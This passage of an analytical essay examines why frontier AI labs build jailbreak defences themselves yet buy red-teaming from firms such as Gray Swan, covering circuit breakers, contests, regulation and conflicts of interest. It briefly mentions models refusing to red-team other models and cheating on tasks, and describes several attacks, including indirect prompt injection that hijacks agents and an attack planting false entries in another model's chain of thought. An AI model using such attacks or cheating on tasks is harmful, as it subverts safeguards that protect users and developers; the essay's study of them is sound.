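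Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, reported that more than 800 empirical tests of the theory had been done by 2006, with broadly supportive results. He also acknowledged an old complaint that economists can use transaction costs to explain almost anything after the fact. That is a risk here too, since one can always attribute a lab's decision to build something in house to the unmeasured trouble of dealing with outsiders. The misfit over text filters is useful because the theory made a prediction there that could fail.

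Specialised investment does not always push work in house, either. *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (Klein, 2009) discusses Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. Once Fisher had invested in assets useful only for General Motors' cars, General Motors could in principle have demanded lower prices and captured part of the assets' value. A supplier that expects this will invest less. But Klein points out that companies know about this danger and design their contracts to avoid it. For example, a lab could pay for the adaptation work in advance, and a supplier could agree to let the lab keep using the code if the relationship ended.

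### Who profits from a published method

Even an inventor who finds a willing partner may earn little. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece asked why companies that pioneer a technology so often lose to those that follow. One of his examples is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed extensive training and servicing to use it, which EMI was poorly placed to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and could copy the scanner's main features. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

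Teece explained such cases by how easily others can copy an invention and who owns the "complementary assets" needed to make money from it, such as factories, distribution and customer support. If copying is easy and these assets are scarce, their owners can take most of the profit. He said the formula for Coca-Cola's syrup is relatively easy to protect, while the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best solution to certain planning problems, is almost impossible to protect.

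Rerouting is a published algorithm, so it belongs with the second example. The labs control the complementary assets, which are the frontier model, the computers that run it and its user base. Teece's account therefore suggests that labs could use rerouting and keep nearly all the benefit. Gray Swan would do better to sell something harder to copy.

On his account, labs also have a reason to avoid long commitments to suppliers. In a young industry, companies try many competing designs before one becomes standard, and the early favourites often lose out. Defences against jailbreaks appear to be at this stage. A lab that committed to a supplier of one method in early 2025 might have wanted a different method a year later.

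Gans, Hsu and Stern (2000), in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, used data on more than 100 start-ups to study a related choice, whether to compete with established companies or cooperate with them by licensing an invention, forming an alliance or selling the start-up. They found that cooperation was more likely if the start-up had firm control of its intellectual property, if it had venture-capital backing, and if the specialised complementary assets were relatively expensive to control.

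These findings have conflicting implications for Gray Swan. It has little control over a method it has published, which makes a licensing deal less likely. But training and running a frontier model is so expensive that Gray Swan could hardly compete with the labs, which makes cooperation more likely. Kolter described a third option, which was to sell defences to the many businesses that use AI models but do not train them.

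### Reasons particular to AI models

Rerouting requires access to a model's weights, which labs guard closely because anyone who steals them has the model. Every outside company with access adds another way for the weights to leak. A lab could avoid this by running the supplier's code on its own computers, but the supplier would then have to reveal its method.

Kolter thought that people concerned with AI security focused too much on stolen weights. Competitors can also reproduce much of a model's ability by training on its answers, a process called distillation, and a lab cannot fully prevent this while selling access to the model. Sharing the weights would still be riskier, because distillation takes work and does not produce an exact copy.

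User data presents a similar problem. A lab can measure refusals on its own production traffic, as Anthropic did. A supplier without access to that traffic would have to tune its defence on public collections such as WildChat, and sharing private conversations with the supplier would raise privacy concerns.

Rerouting is also hard to separate from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Rerouting can disturb the refusals a model has already learned, and later training can undo the rerouting. Whoever applies rerouting therefore needs to know what every other training team is doing, and may have to redo it after a late change. An outside supplier would need early notice of a lab's plans for unreleased models, which the lab has commercial reasons to keep secret.

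Frequent releases leave labs less time to negotiate the use of outside safety techniques. xAI, for example, published cards for five Grok models between August 2025 and August 2026. Urgent repairs leave even less time, as when Anthropic trained a new classifier after a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

Labs may also worry that attackers will learn how a defence works. If a supplier sells the same defence to many companies, an attacker can practise on the customer that monitors its traffic least carefully, then use the successful attacks on the others. An attacker has fewer places to practise if only one lab uses the defence.

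Finally, the developer remains responsible if a bought safeguard fails. California's SB 53 regulates the developer of a frontier model, and users who receive dangerous or offensive answers will blame the company whose name is on the product. A lab therefore needs staff who understand its safeguards well enough to explain a failure and fix it. This is a reason to keep expertise in house, but the lab does not have to build every safeguard itself, just as carmakers answer for cars that contain other companies' parts.

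Access to weights and the links with post-training are strong reasons to keep rerouting and probes in house, but these reasons do not apply to a separate text filter. If labs build their own filters anyway, the more likely reasons are user data, speed and secrecy.

### An illustrative comparison of costs

Some invented figures show how these considerations could affect a decision. Suppose a lab wants a new built-in safeguard for the six models it will release over three years. Developing and maintaining its own would take five engineers, each costing $1 million a year including computing. A supplier offers an equally good defence for $2 million a year, plus $500,000 to fit it to each new model. The lab would also need one engineer to work with the supplier and $1 million for contracts and security checks.

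| Cost over three years, in $ million | Build | License |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's engineers | 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Licence fee | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Fitting to six models | Included above | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Contracts and security checks | 0 | 1 |
| Total without delays | 15 | 13 |
| One extra day per release, at $5 million a day | 0 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Total with delays | 15 | 43 |

Without delays, licensing saves the lab $2 million. If working with the supplier holds up each release by one day, and a day's delay costs $5 million, building is $28 million cheaper. The two options cost the same at a delay of about 1.6 hours per release. For a small developer that loses $50,000 for each day of delay, each release would have to be held up by nearly a week before building became cheaper.

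The assumed cost of delay is therefore what reverses the result, and it favours building mainly at the largest companies. But a supplier could also be faster than an in-house team. If it had a finished product that brought each release forward by a day, licensing would be $32 million cheaper than building.

The comparison also assumes that both defences work equally well. Suppose a serious failure would cost the lab $500 million. To offset the $28 million disadvantage, the supplier's defence would have to reduce the chance of such a failure by 5.6 percentage points over the three years. A lab might believe a failure would cost that much, given that the Fable 5 jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. The supplier would still need good evidence that its defence was that much better.

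Because rerouting is public, the lab has a third option. It could skip most of the research and have perhaps two engineers adapt the published version, for $6 million over three years. Even without delays, a licence would then make sense only if the supplier's help were worth another $7 million.

### The case for specialist suppliers

Shlegeris suggested that labs might put Gray Swan out of business by making their models better at following even carelessly written instructions from business customers. Kolter accepted that the models would get better at this, but doubted that it was the labs' top priority. He thought customers would benefit from working with a company that made it one.

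Earlier in the conversation, Kolter said that companies have a clear business reason to fix prompt injection, because nobody will use an agent that occasionally leaks a company's private files. The two remarks are compatible if labs work hard on failures that would drive away nearly every customer and less hard on each customer's particular needs. That is a good argument for selling to other businesses but a weaker one for selling to labs, which have strong reasons to deal with the most serious failures themselves.

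A specialist may also have stronger incentives. In his 2009 lecture, Williamson contrasted an independent company, which keeps what it earns, with a department inside a larger firm, where rewards depend less on results. He also explained why a buyer that acquires its supplier cannot easily preserve the supplier's incentives. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, so its promise to leave the supplier's rewards alone is hard to enforce. A lab that bought a robustness company might therefore weaken the motivation that had made the company worth buying.

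Kolter also argued that customers might not want to rely on one company for everything. A developer that makes both the model and its safeguards may overlook the same weakness in each. But a lab can get some variety without an outside supplier, as Anthropic did by combining a probe with a separate classifier. And if every lab bought the same defence from a specialist, one successful attack could work against all of them.

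Labs that work in house also duplicate each other's efforts. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, each built a similar probe-based monitor. Gans and colleagues list avoiding duplicate investment as one benefit of cooperation between start-ups and established companies. Arrow argued that once information exists, society gains most if everyone can have it for no more than the cost of passing it on.

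Arrow's argument supports publishing methods more than licensing them, and the labs had published theirs. Most of the remaining duplication is the work of fitting a method to each model, which a shared supplier would also have to repeat. Under Williamson's stricter test for waste, an arrangement counts as inefficient only if someone can describe a workable alternative that would be better even after the cost of switching. Applying that test to frontier safeguards would require cost figures from both labs and suppliers.

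Large companies do sometimes buy important parts from smaller ones. Teece noted that no computer maker could keep up with semiconductors, displays, disk drives and networking alone. IBM used Microsoft's operating system in its first personal computer partly because Microsoft could deliver it sooner than an in-house team could have, which helped IBM reach the market in time.

Smaller developers have the most to gain from outside specialists. A company with 20 engineers cannot put five of them on one safeguard, and if it releases one model a year, a permanent team would have little to do between releases. It also loses less from a short delay. Many such companies build on another developer's model without access to its weights, so they cannot use rerouting or probes and need a defence that works from outside the model, like the content filter Microsoft offers its Azure customers.

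The best argument for a frontier lab to use a specialist may be the specialist's knowledge of attacks. A company that tests many developers' models can learn about a new jailbreak on one of them before anyone tries it on the others. This resembles the pooling of orders that Williamson described in 1979, except that the specialist pools attacks. Gray Swan advertises attacks discovered by more than 23,000 outside researchers, and says it trains its own filter on those that reliably work against the latest frontier models. These are a seller's claims, but few labs could easily assemble a group of that size. However, a lab can get much of the benefit by paying the specialist to attack its models and training its own safeguards on the results, without licensing a defence.

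## The view that labs buy testing and leave defences to other customers

Gray Swan earns most of its revenue from AI labs, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translated Forbes profile of the company. The profile lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the labs Gray Swan serves. As far as outsiders can tell, these labs mostly pay the company to attack their models. Gray Swan sells its main defence, a filter called Cygnal, largely to businesses that build products on those models.

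Labs seem willing to pay the inventors of circuit breakers to find weaknesses, as long as the labs can fix them themselves. A general preference for in-house work would not explain this, because labs that wanted to do all their own safety work would also do their own testing.

### From a published defence to three products

Gray Swan's founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, were known for an attack called GCG before they helped invent circuit breakers. In 2023 they and their colleagues showed that GCG, one of the attacks later used to test circuit breakers, could get past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Forbes reports that OpenAI became Gray Swan's first customer less than a month after Gray Swan launched, and used Gray Swan's technology to try to jailbreak its o1 models.

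Gray Swan's public contests began soon afterwards. In August 2024, the company announced on its *Latest News* page a jailbreaking championship with $40,000 in bounties. These contests became the Arena, a website where people compete for prize money by getting AI models to break their rules. Labs that sponsor a contest help decide what counts as breaking the rules. One regular competitor, a security engineer at a games company, told Forbes they had earned $10,000 by attempting more than 1,000 challenges over nearly a year.

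The contests have become harder. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that skilled contestants in the first contest could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Some open models from Chinese labs lasted only minutes. The contest that opened in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI. Contestants had to hijack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for labs, sometimes with models that have no guardrails, and the vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

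Gray Swan uses the attacks from the Arena to train Shade, an AI system that attacks other AI systems. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a podcast from June 2026, Kolter gave two reasons why a lab can't simply use an ordinary frontier model for this. Safety training often makes such a model refuse to jailbreak another model, and greater general ability does not by itself make a model good at red teaming. Kolter said that Shade now breaks models better than people do. Fredrikson narrowed the claim, saying that Shade finds more breaks in a fixed time on a particular set of tasks.

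Shade attacks a model repeatedly, which gives a fuller picture than a single attempt. VentureBeat reported that its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰). The reported rate is a little lower, which would be expected if some scenarios are much harder to break than others. A developer that published only the single-attempt rate would make the model look far safer against a persistent attacker than it is.

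The third product, Cygnal, is a separate model that reads what goes into an AI agent and what the agent tries to do. Customers write rules in ordinary language, such as never sending financial records outside the company, and Cygnal blocks actions that break them. Fredrikson said what the agent does matters more than the attack on it. A programmer who has left a coding agent running for three hours does not want it to stop just because it read a malicious instruction. Cygnal can let the agent continue and step in only if the agent is about to obey the instruction.

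Kolter said Cygnal is most clearly worth buying for a business that has its own rules, cannot enforce them through prompting, and cannot write them as fixed access controls because they are too vague. He said it works well for coding agents with few plug-ins but could not yet cover everything that OpenClaw, an agent with wide control of a user's computer and accounts, can do.

Unlike circuit breakers, Cygnal runs outside the protected model and needs no access to its weights, so a company can use it with a model it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic.

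### What happened to circuit breakers as a product

Gray Swan still markets circuit breakers to model builders. Its sales page for them, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers "weight-level safety training" based on its circuit-breaker research. The company says it built this service for developers of open-weight models. A filter gives such models little protection because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter.

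On the page, Gray Swan promises safety training that is harder to remove by fine-tuning, with almost no loss of ability. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia text casts doubt on the claim that the training is harder to remove, though Gray Swan may have improved its methods since.

The one sign of a possible customer is in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. On December 2, 2026, Gray Swan added results for a model it labels "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Nemotron is a family of open models from the chipmaker Nvidia, and Cygnet was the name of the strongest circuit-breaker model in 2024. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that attackers compromised the standard version 94.3% of the time within 15 prompt-injection attempts, the worst result on the tracker. Nvidia and Gray Swan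 also developed 12 safety benchmarks together.

The label suggests that Gray Swan made a hardened version of Nvidia's model, perhaps with a method descended from rerouting. It does not show which method Gray Swan used or whether Nvidia plans to release the hardened model. If the method was related to rerouting and Nvidia released the model, circuit breakers or something close to them would have reached a large developer's product through the open-weight market, where a developer can only put safeguards in the model itself.

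### Checking the company's claims

Gray Swan announced a $40 million funding round on May 28, 2026, led by the investment firms Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Forbes put the company's value at $200 million. Link (2026) claimed in the company's announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, that Gray Swan had more than 20 customers and had been cited in 11 recent system cards, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

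Anthropic's documents support part of this. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called that model its most robust to date on the external Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan lists among its own tests. The cards confirm that Anthropic relies on Gray Swan's tests for successive models, but they do not confirm the total of 11 or what OpenAI and Meta use.

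A citation also doesn't show that a lab bought anything, because a lab can run a published benchmark without paying its makers. Several developers report results on AgentHarm, for example. The contest sponsorships are better evidence of spending, because somebody has to fund the prizes.

Gray Swan sometimes works closely with the companies whose models it tests. According to an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Gray Swan and Anthropic together found and corrected errors in how a benchmark graded attacks, and Anthropic published the corrected numbers. Gray Swan maintains this benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Correcting a faulty test is good practice, and the developer is well placed to notice the faults, but it has more reason to look for errors that make its model look worse than for errors that make it look better.

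### Why a test is easier to sell than a defence

On the podcast, the host said that Anthropic does a lot of red teaming itself and asked what it and other labs outsource. Fredrikson named the Arena's community of human attackers and Gray Swan's automated red teaming, and did not mention Cygnal. Both founders have an interest in presenting their testing as indispensable to labs, but there are good reasons to think labs would prefer to buy it.

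The most obvious reason for labs to buy testing is independence, which a lab cannot produce for itself however good its own red team is. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the big labs, gives three uses for outside assessment: confirming safety claims, adding independent methods and bringing in extra expertise. OpenAI's account of its own external testing adds public trust and protection against blind spots. Gray Swan's sales page promises labs findings rigorous enough to cite in a model card. A defence gains much less from coming from outside, because a filter that blocks 95% of attacks does so whoever made it.

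A lab can also tell more easily whether a test was worth the money than whether a defence was. If a contestant finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the lab can confirm the result by running the prompt again. The seller of a defence can only show that attackers have failed so far, and the record of published defences gives buyers little reason to expect that to continue.

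Attack data is more useful when it comes from many customers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people took part in an Arena contest in November 2026. They sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models and broke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. A lab that ran the same contest alone would see only the attacks on its own models, and would learn later about a technique that first worked on a competitor's.

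The price is also low. Gray Swan says it has paid out just over $1 million in prizes across 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents per conversation. If the four sponsors of the October contest had split its prize fund equally, each would have paid $75,000, and a lab would struggle to hire one good security researcher for that amount. Gray Swan has not disclosed the actual split or its own fees.

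Skilled attackers may also be getting scarcer. Fredrikson told Kahn that testing agents takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has had to work to keep its community of 15,000 from shrinking, and has added beginner challenges and training certificates. If every lab kept its own community, the labs would be competing for many of the same people.

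Finally, a test does not change the product, so it does not slow down answers, make the model refuse harmless requests or interfere with other training. A dissatisfied lab can end the contract without removing anything from its model. A basic test may require no more access than a paying customer has. But a bought defence, even a separate filter, becomes part of a service that millions of people depend on.

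Labs can still build defences from the test results, and Gray Swan offers safety teams a steady supply of attacks for that purpose on its sales page. The lab still controls how the defence works and which harmless requests it blocks by mistake.

The GPT-5.5 system card shows a similar division of labour. OpenAI lists its cyber safeguards as safety training, a conversation monitor, action against abusive accounts, trust-based access, and security controls. It also lists tests of those safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute and external red-teamers.

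### Other testers, and testing done in house

Gray Swan is one of many outside testers. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired Irregular, a start-up that checks how people might use models for cyberattacks or fraud. More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours testing GPT-5 for OpenAI, according to the model's system card, as quoted by CyberScoop.

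Some testing costs the labs little or nothing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but by combining them with an attack that hijacked the AI itself, they took control of the agent's session in about half of their attempts.

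Outsiders can also test a released model without the lab's invitation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The highest estimate was more than 100 times the lowest, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000.

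The labs are probably the biggest threat to the business of selling attacks. OpenAI has built its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, which MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes. The researchers started with a language model not trained to hack and set it against several others. Over many rounds, GPT-Red learned to attack while its opponents learned to defend themselves, in simulated settings such as web browsing, email and code editing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against it and called the result its most robust release yet.

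GPT-Red also found an attack that the researchers had not seen before. The attack inserts a false entry into another model's chain of thought, so that the model treats a made-up fact as one it has already checked.

The refusals Kolter describes are little obstacle to OpenAI, because a lab can train a version of its own model to attack. GPT-Red therefore weakens the claim that labs buy testing because they can't do it themselves. OpenAI did not sponsor the October contest, three months after the GPT-Red story, but one absence proves little, and Kahn still listed it among the companies that Gray Swan helps. A lab can't provide independent testing of its own models, so outside testing may shift from finding new attacks to checking the lab's claims.

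That kind of checking requires much deeper access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Zvi named them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

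Critics thought the access fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees it has not approved in advance, and they cannot read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The secrecy that makes labs reluctant to give suppliers of defences access evidently applies to testers too, once a test involves more than sending prompts to a finished model.

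### Outside defences that labs do use

Child protection is the clearest exception to the pattern. According to the system card for Sora, a video generator OpenAI released in December 2024, the company used Safer, a tool from the nonprofit Thorn. Safer turns an uploaded image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. OpenAI also used a Thorn classifier to find abuse images that nobody had catalogued.

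This is a third-party defence in a frontier developer's product, so labs do not refuse such defences on principle. But the case is unusual, partly because the law forbids ordinary companies from collecting the images they would need to build such a tool. Specialist organisations already hold fingerprints of these images, and a list becomes more complete as more of them contribute. Companies also largely agree on what to block, whereas each lab has its own rules about hacking or biology. And the tool works on uploaded files, so a lab can add it without changing the model.

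Circuit breakers have almost none of these advantages. A lab can legally write its own harmful examples, and it has to fit the training to its own model and rules.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI is a partial exception. Zvi reported that Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to examine the internals of OpenAI's models and to monitor and debug training runs. Labs have supposedly been unwilling to give an outside supplier's tool this kind of access to a frontier model. The tool is for assessment for now, but if it reliably detected dangerous behaviour during training, OpenAI would have an obvious reason to keep using it as a safeguard.

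In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes software for finding weaknesses in AI applications, and build its technology into Frontier, a platform for businesses that run AI agents. The acquisition partly fits the view that labs buy testing, because Promptfoo is best known for testing. But OpenAI planned to offer the technology to its own business customers, which puts it in competition with Gray Swan, which hopes such customers will replace labs as its main source of growth.

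Labs already compete in the market for filters. Meta publishes a filter model called Llama Guard, and OpenAI and Google have released similar ones that anyone can download. The podcast's host doubted that companies would use these free models in production. Kolter thought some would and said he was a "huge fan" of such open models. He did not know why labs release them, but he took the releases as a sign that the main model needs something alongside it.

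A lab's product could also contain an outside defence without the public knowing. Kolter said that Cygnal was behind some guardrails already on the market but did not name them. Suppliers often agree to stay anonymous when another company sells their work under its own brand. He was probably referring to business software, but his remark illustrates how much more fully the public record covers tests than defences. Labs gain far more credibility by naming their testers than by naming the makers of their filters.

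### What the law asks for

Legal requirements could strengthen the demand for testing, because recent AI laws say much more about assessment than about particular defences.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which must include how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. When they release a model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it had used none, though this might bring bad publicity. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

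Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They are exempt if, for instance, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The code also calls for safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. It gives examples, such as filtering inputs and outputs or training a model to refuse, but lets developers choose.

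A lab could therefore satisfy all four without buying anyone's defence, but the Illinois law and the European code give it a reason to pay for outside assessment. None of the four existed when OpenAI hired Gray Swan in 2024, so they cannot explain how the market began. Their effect so far seems modest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that labs had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

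A legal duty to hire an auditor also doesn't guarantee more red teaming. An auditor might mainly check that a company followed its own written procedures, which an accounting firm can do. Kolter made a similar complaint about SOC 2, a widely used standard for checking a company's data security, which he said was shaped more by accountants than by security experts. Gray Swan would benefit if regulators asked for attacks on the model itself.

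### Zico Kolter's two roles

Kolter helps run Gray Swan, which tests OpenAI's models, and he also leads the committee that can delay their release. OpenAI (2024) disclosed the connection when it appointed him to its board in August 2024, describing him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. In its 2026 funding announcement, Gray Swan called him its co-founder and chief scientist, which is a considerably closer tie.

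The two roles overlapped almost immediately. Gray Swan was hired to attack the o1 models. In September 2024 Kolter became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which had reviewed the safety evaluations of o1-preview before its launch, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. The committee also recommended more independent assessment of OpenAI's models. Many people with no financial stake have given the same sensible advice, but it also favours companies like Gray Swan. It is not public whether the committee saw Gray Swan's results.

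His position became more important in late 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight part of their agreements on OpenAI's new corporate structure. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He is not on the for-profit company's board, but he can observe its meetings. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* quoted him as saying that the committee can request delays until OpenAI has taken certain safety measures. He would not say whether it had ever done so. He still led the committee in September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined it, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

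OpenAI might choose Gray Swan because Kolter sits on its board, or Gray Swan might go easy on a customer he helps to oversee. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also take a risk when they let Gray Swan test their models, in some cases before release, because one of its founders is a director of their main rival. Both sponsored the October 2026 contest, so they apparently consider the risk acceptable. Nondisclosure agreements and limits on who sees the results could reduce it.

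There is no known public rule on whether Kolter steps aside when OpenAI hires Gray Swan or when the committee discusses Gray Swan's findings. He may well do so, since boards commonly require it, but the committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

Gray Swan has an independence policy for its public tracker, under which it says it pays for the evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, iAfrica reported. The results show no obvious favouritism. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating on tasks, at 0.8%, but Google's models did best against prompt injection, and the model that did worst came from Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner in developing benchmarks. Rankings alone can't rule out bias, because Gray Swan also chooses what to measure, but other researchers can compare them with results from testers such as FAR.AI.

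Gray Swan would have a more ordinary conflict of interest even if Kolter left OpenAI. It sells both the test that finds a problem and a filter that reduces it, so it profits when a test goes badly. On the podcast, Kolter suggested that an insurer could use Shade to judge whether a company's AI was too risky to cover, and then recommend protections such as Cygnal. He called the idea hypothetical and said that Gray Swan should not be the only provider. Labs that buy the test and make their own fixes largely avoid this conflict.

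## What adoption by a major developer says about a method's maturity

A lab may build its own safeguards, or buy tests instead of defences, for reasons that have little to do with whether an outside method works. Its choice is therefore an uncertain guide to the method's quality. The choice is still some evidence, because the lab has usually run tests that outsiders never see. How much outsiders can infer from it depends on what they mean by "mature", which can refer to at least five properties.

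| Property | What it means for a safeguard | What a lab's adoption suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in the laboratory | It stops known attacks on a benchmark | Probably yes, since the lab could easily check |
| Robust to adaptive attack | It holds up against people who know how it works | Little, because labs knowingly deploy defences that skilled attackers can beat |
| Affordable at scale | Its computing cost and false alarms are tolerable across millions of requests | A good deal, because the lab bears those costs |
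| Maintainable | Staff can update it and carry it over to new models | Something at first, and more after several releases |
| Sufficient for the risk | The harm that still gets through is acceptable | Only that the lab was willing to accept it |

These properties can conflict. When Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini, one design missed only 3.9% of adaptive attacks, the best result of any classifier in the comparison. But it flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts, which would make it useless in a product. The probe they selected for further work flagged few of those prompts but missed far more attacks.

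Whether a safeguard is sufficient depends on the harm as well as the method. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and 1,000 people a year each try once to get past it. About ten will succeed. Ten successes would add little to phishing, which is already common, but could be a catastrophe if those people wanted help making a pandemic virus.

### NASA's readiness levels

Engineers in other fields often describe maturity with a scale from NASA. The agency credits its researcher Stan Sadin with conceiving the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974. It formally defined those levels in 1989 and expanded the scale to nine in the 1990s.

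NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives a definition and an exit criterion for each level. Level 1 requires peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research. For software, level 4 means that developers have joined the critical components and checked them in a laboratory. By level 6, a prototype has worked on realistic problems at full scale. At level 8 the software is complete, debugged and documented, and at level 9 it has also operated successfully in real use, with documented results.

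Rerouting has reached at least level 4, because its inventors trained complete models and tested them. Whether it has reached level 6 depends on the product, since an 8-billion-parameter model is full scale for a company that releases small open models but a small prototype for a frontier lab. NASA noted in an archived version of *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* that some technologies, such as information systems, need more precise categories than the basic levels.

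Google's probes are in public versions of Gemini, which suggests level 9. But the exit criterion for that level is documented results from operation, and the error rates Kramár and colleagues published come from test sets, some of which they built from user traffic.

The scale fits jailbreak defences badly because they face an adversary. Engineers can measure the heat and radiation a spacecraft will meet and reproduce them in a test chamber, and radiation does not change in response to the shielding. A project cannot leave level 4 until it documents the environment in which the technology will work. Nobody can do that fully for a jailbreak defence, because attackers keep inventing new methods and some read the paper describing the defence.

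A failure rate also means something different when an adversary chooses the inputs. A filter that misses one attack wording in 10,000 would stop 99.99% of attacks if wordings arrived at random. But an attacker who finds the wording that works can use it every time and post it online for others.

A defence can also become less ready after deployment. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 had reached the top level of NASA's technology readiness scale, yet a jailbreak forced Anthropic to train a new classifier.

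### Adoption as evidence of robustness

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a lab's choice might reveal about robustness, the property that outsiders have most trouble judging. Suppose 30% of published defences are robust to adaptive attack. A lab adopts 40% of the robust ones and 20% of the others. Nobody has measured the real rates. For 1,000 published defences, the assumptions give these totals:

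| | Adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not robust | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 adopted defences, 120 are robust, or about 46%. Of the 740 that the lab passed over, 180 are robust, or about 24%. Bayes' rule gives the first result directly:

P(robust | adopted) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.26 ≈ 0.46

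Learning that the lab adopted a defence raises the estimated probability that the defence is robust from 30% to 46%, so it is still more likely to be breakable. The estimate falls by only six points, to 24%, if the lab is known not to have adopted it.

Other adoption rates give stronger or weaker signals, as this table shows with the same 30% starting point.

| Assumption about the lab | Adopts if robust | Adopts if not robust | Estimate after adoption | Estimate after non-adoption |
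|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |
| Adopts cheap methods regardless of robustness | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Rarely adopts a weak method | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Adopts nearly every robust method | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| Rarely adopts any outside method | 4% | 2% | 46% | 30% |

Adoption is most informative when the lab would seldom have chosen a weak method, and non-adoption when it would almost certainly have chosen a good one. Circuit breakers probably fit the last row best. If frontier labs seldom use outside defences in their models, their decision to pass over this one is almost no evidence against it.

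Outsiders also see only what labs disclose. If the lab in the original example announced half of its adoptions, regardless of their quality, the lack of an announcement would lower the estimate to about 28%. Knowing for certain that the lab had not adopted the method would lower it to 24%.

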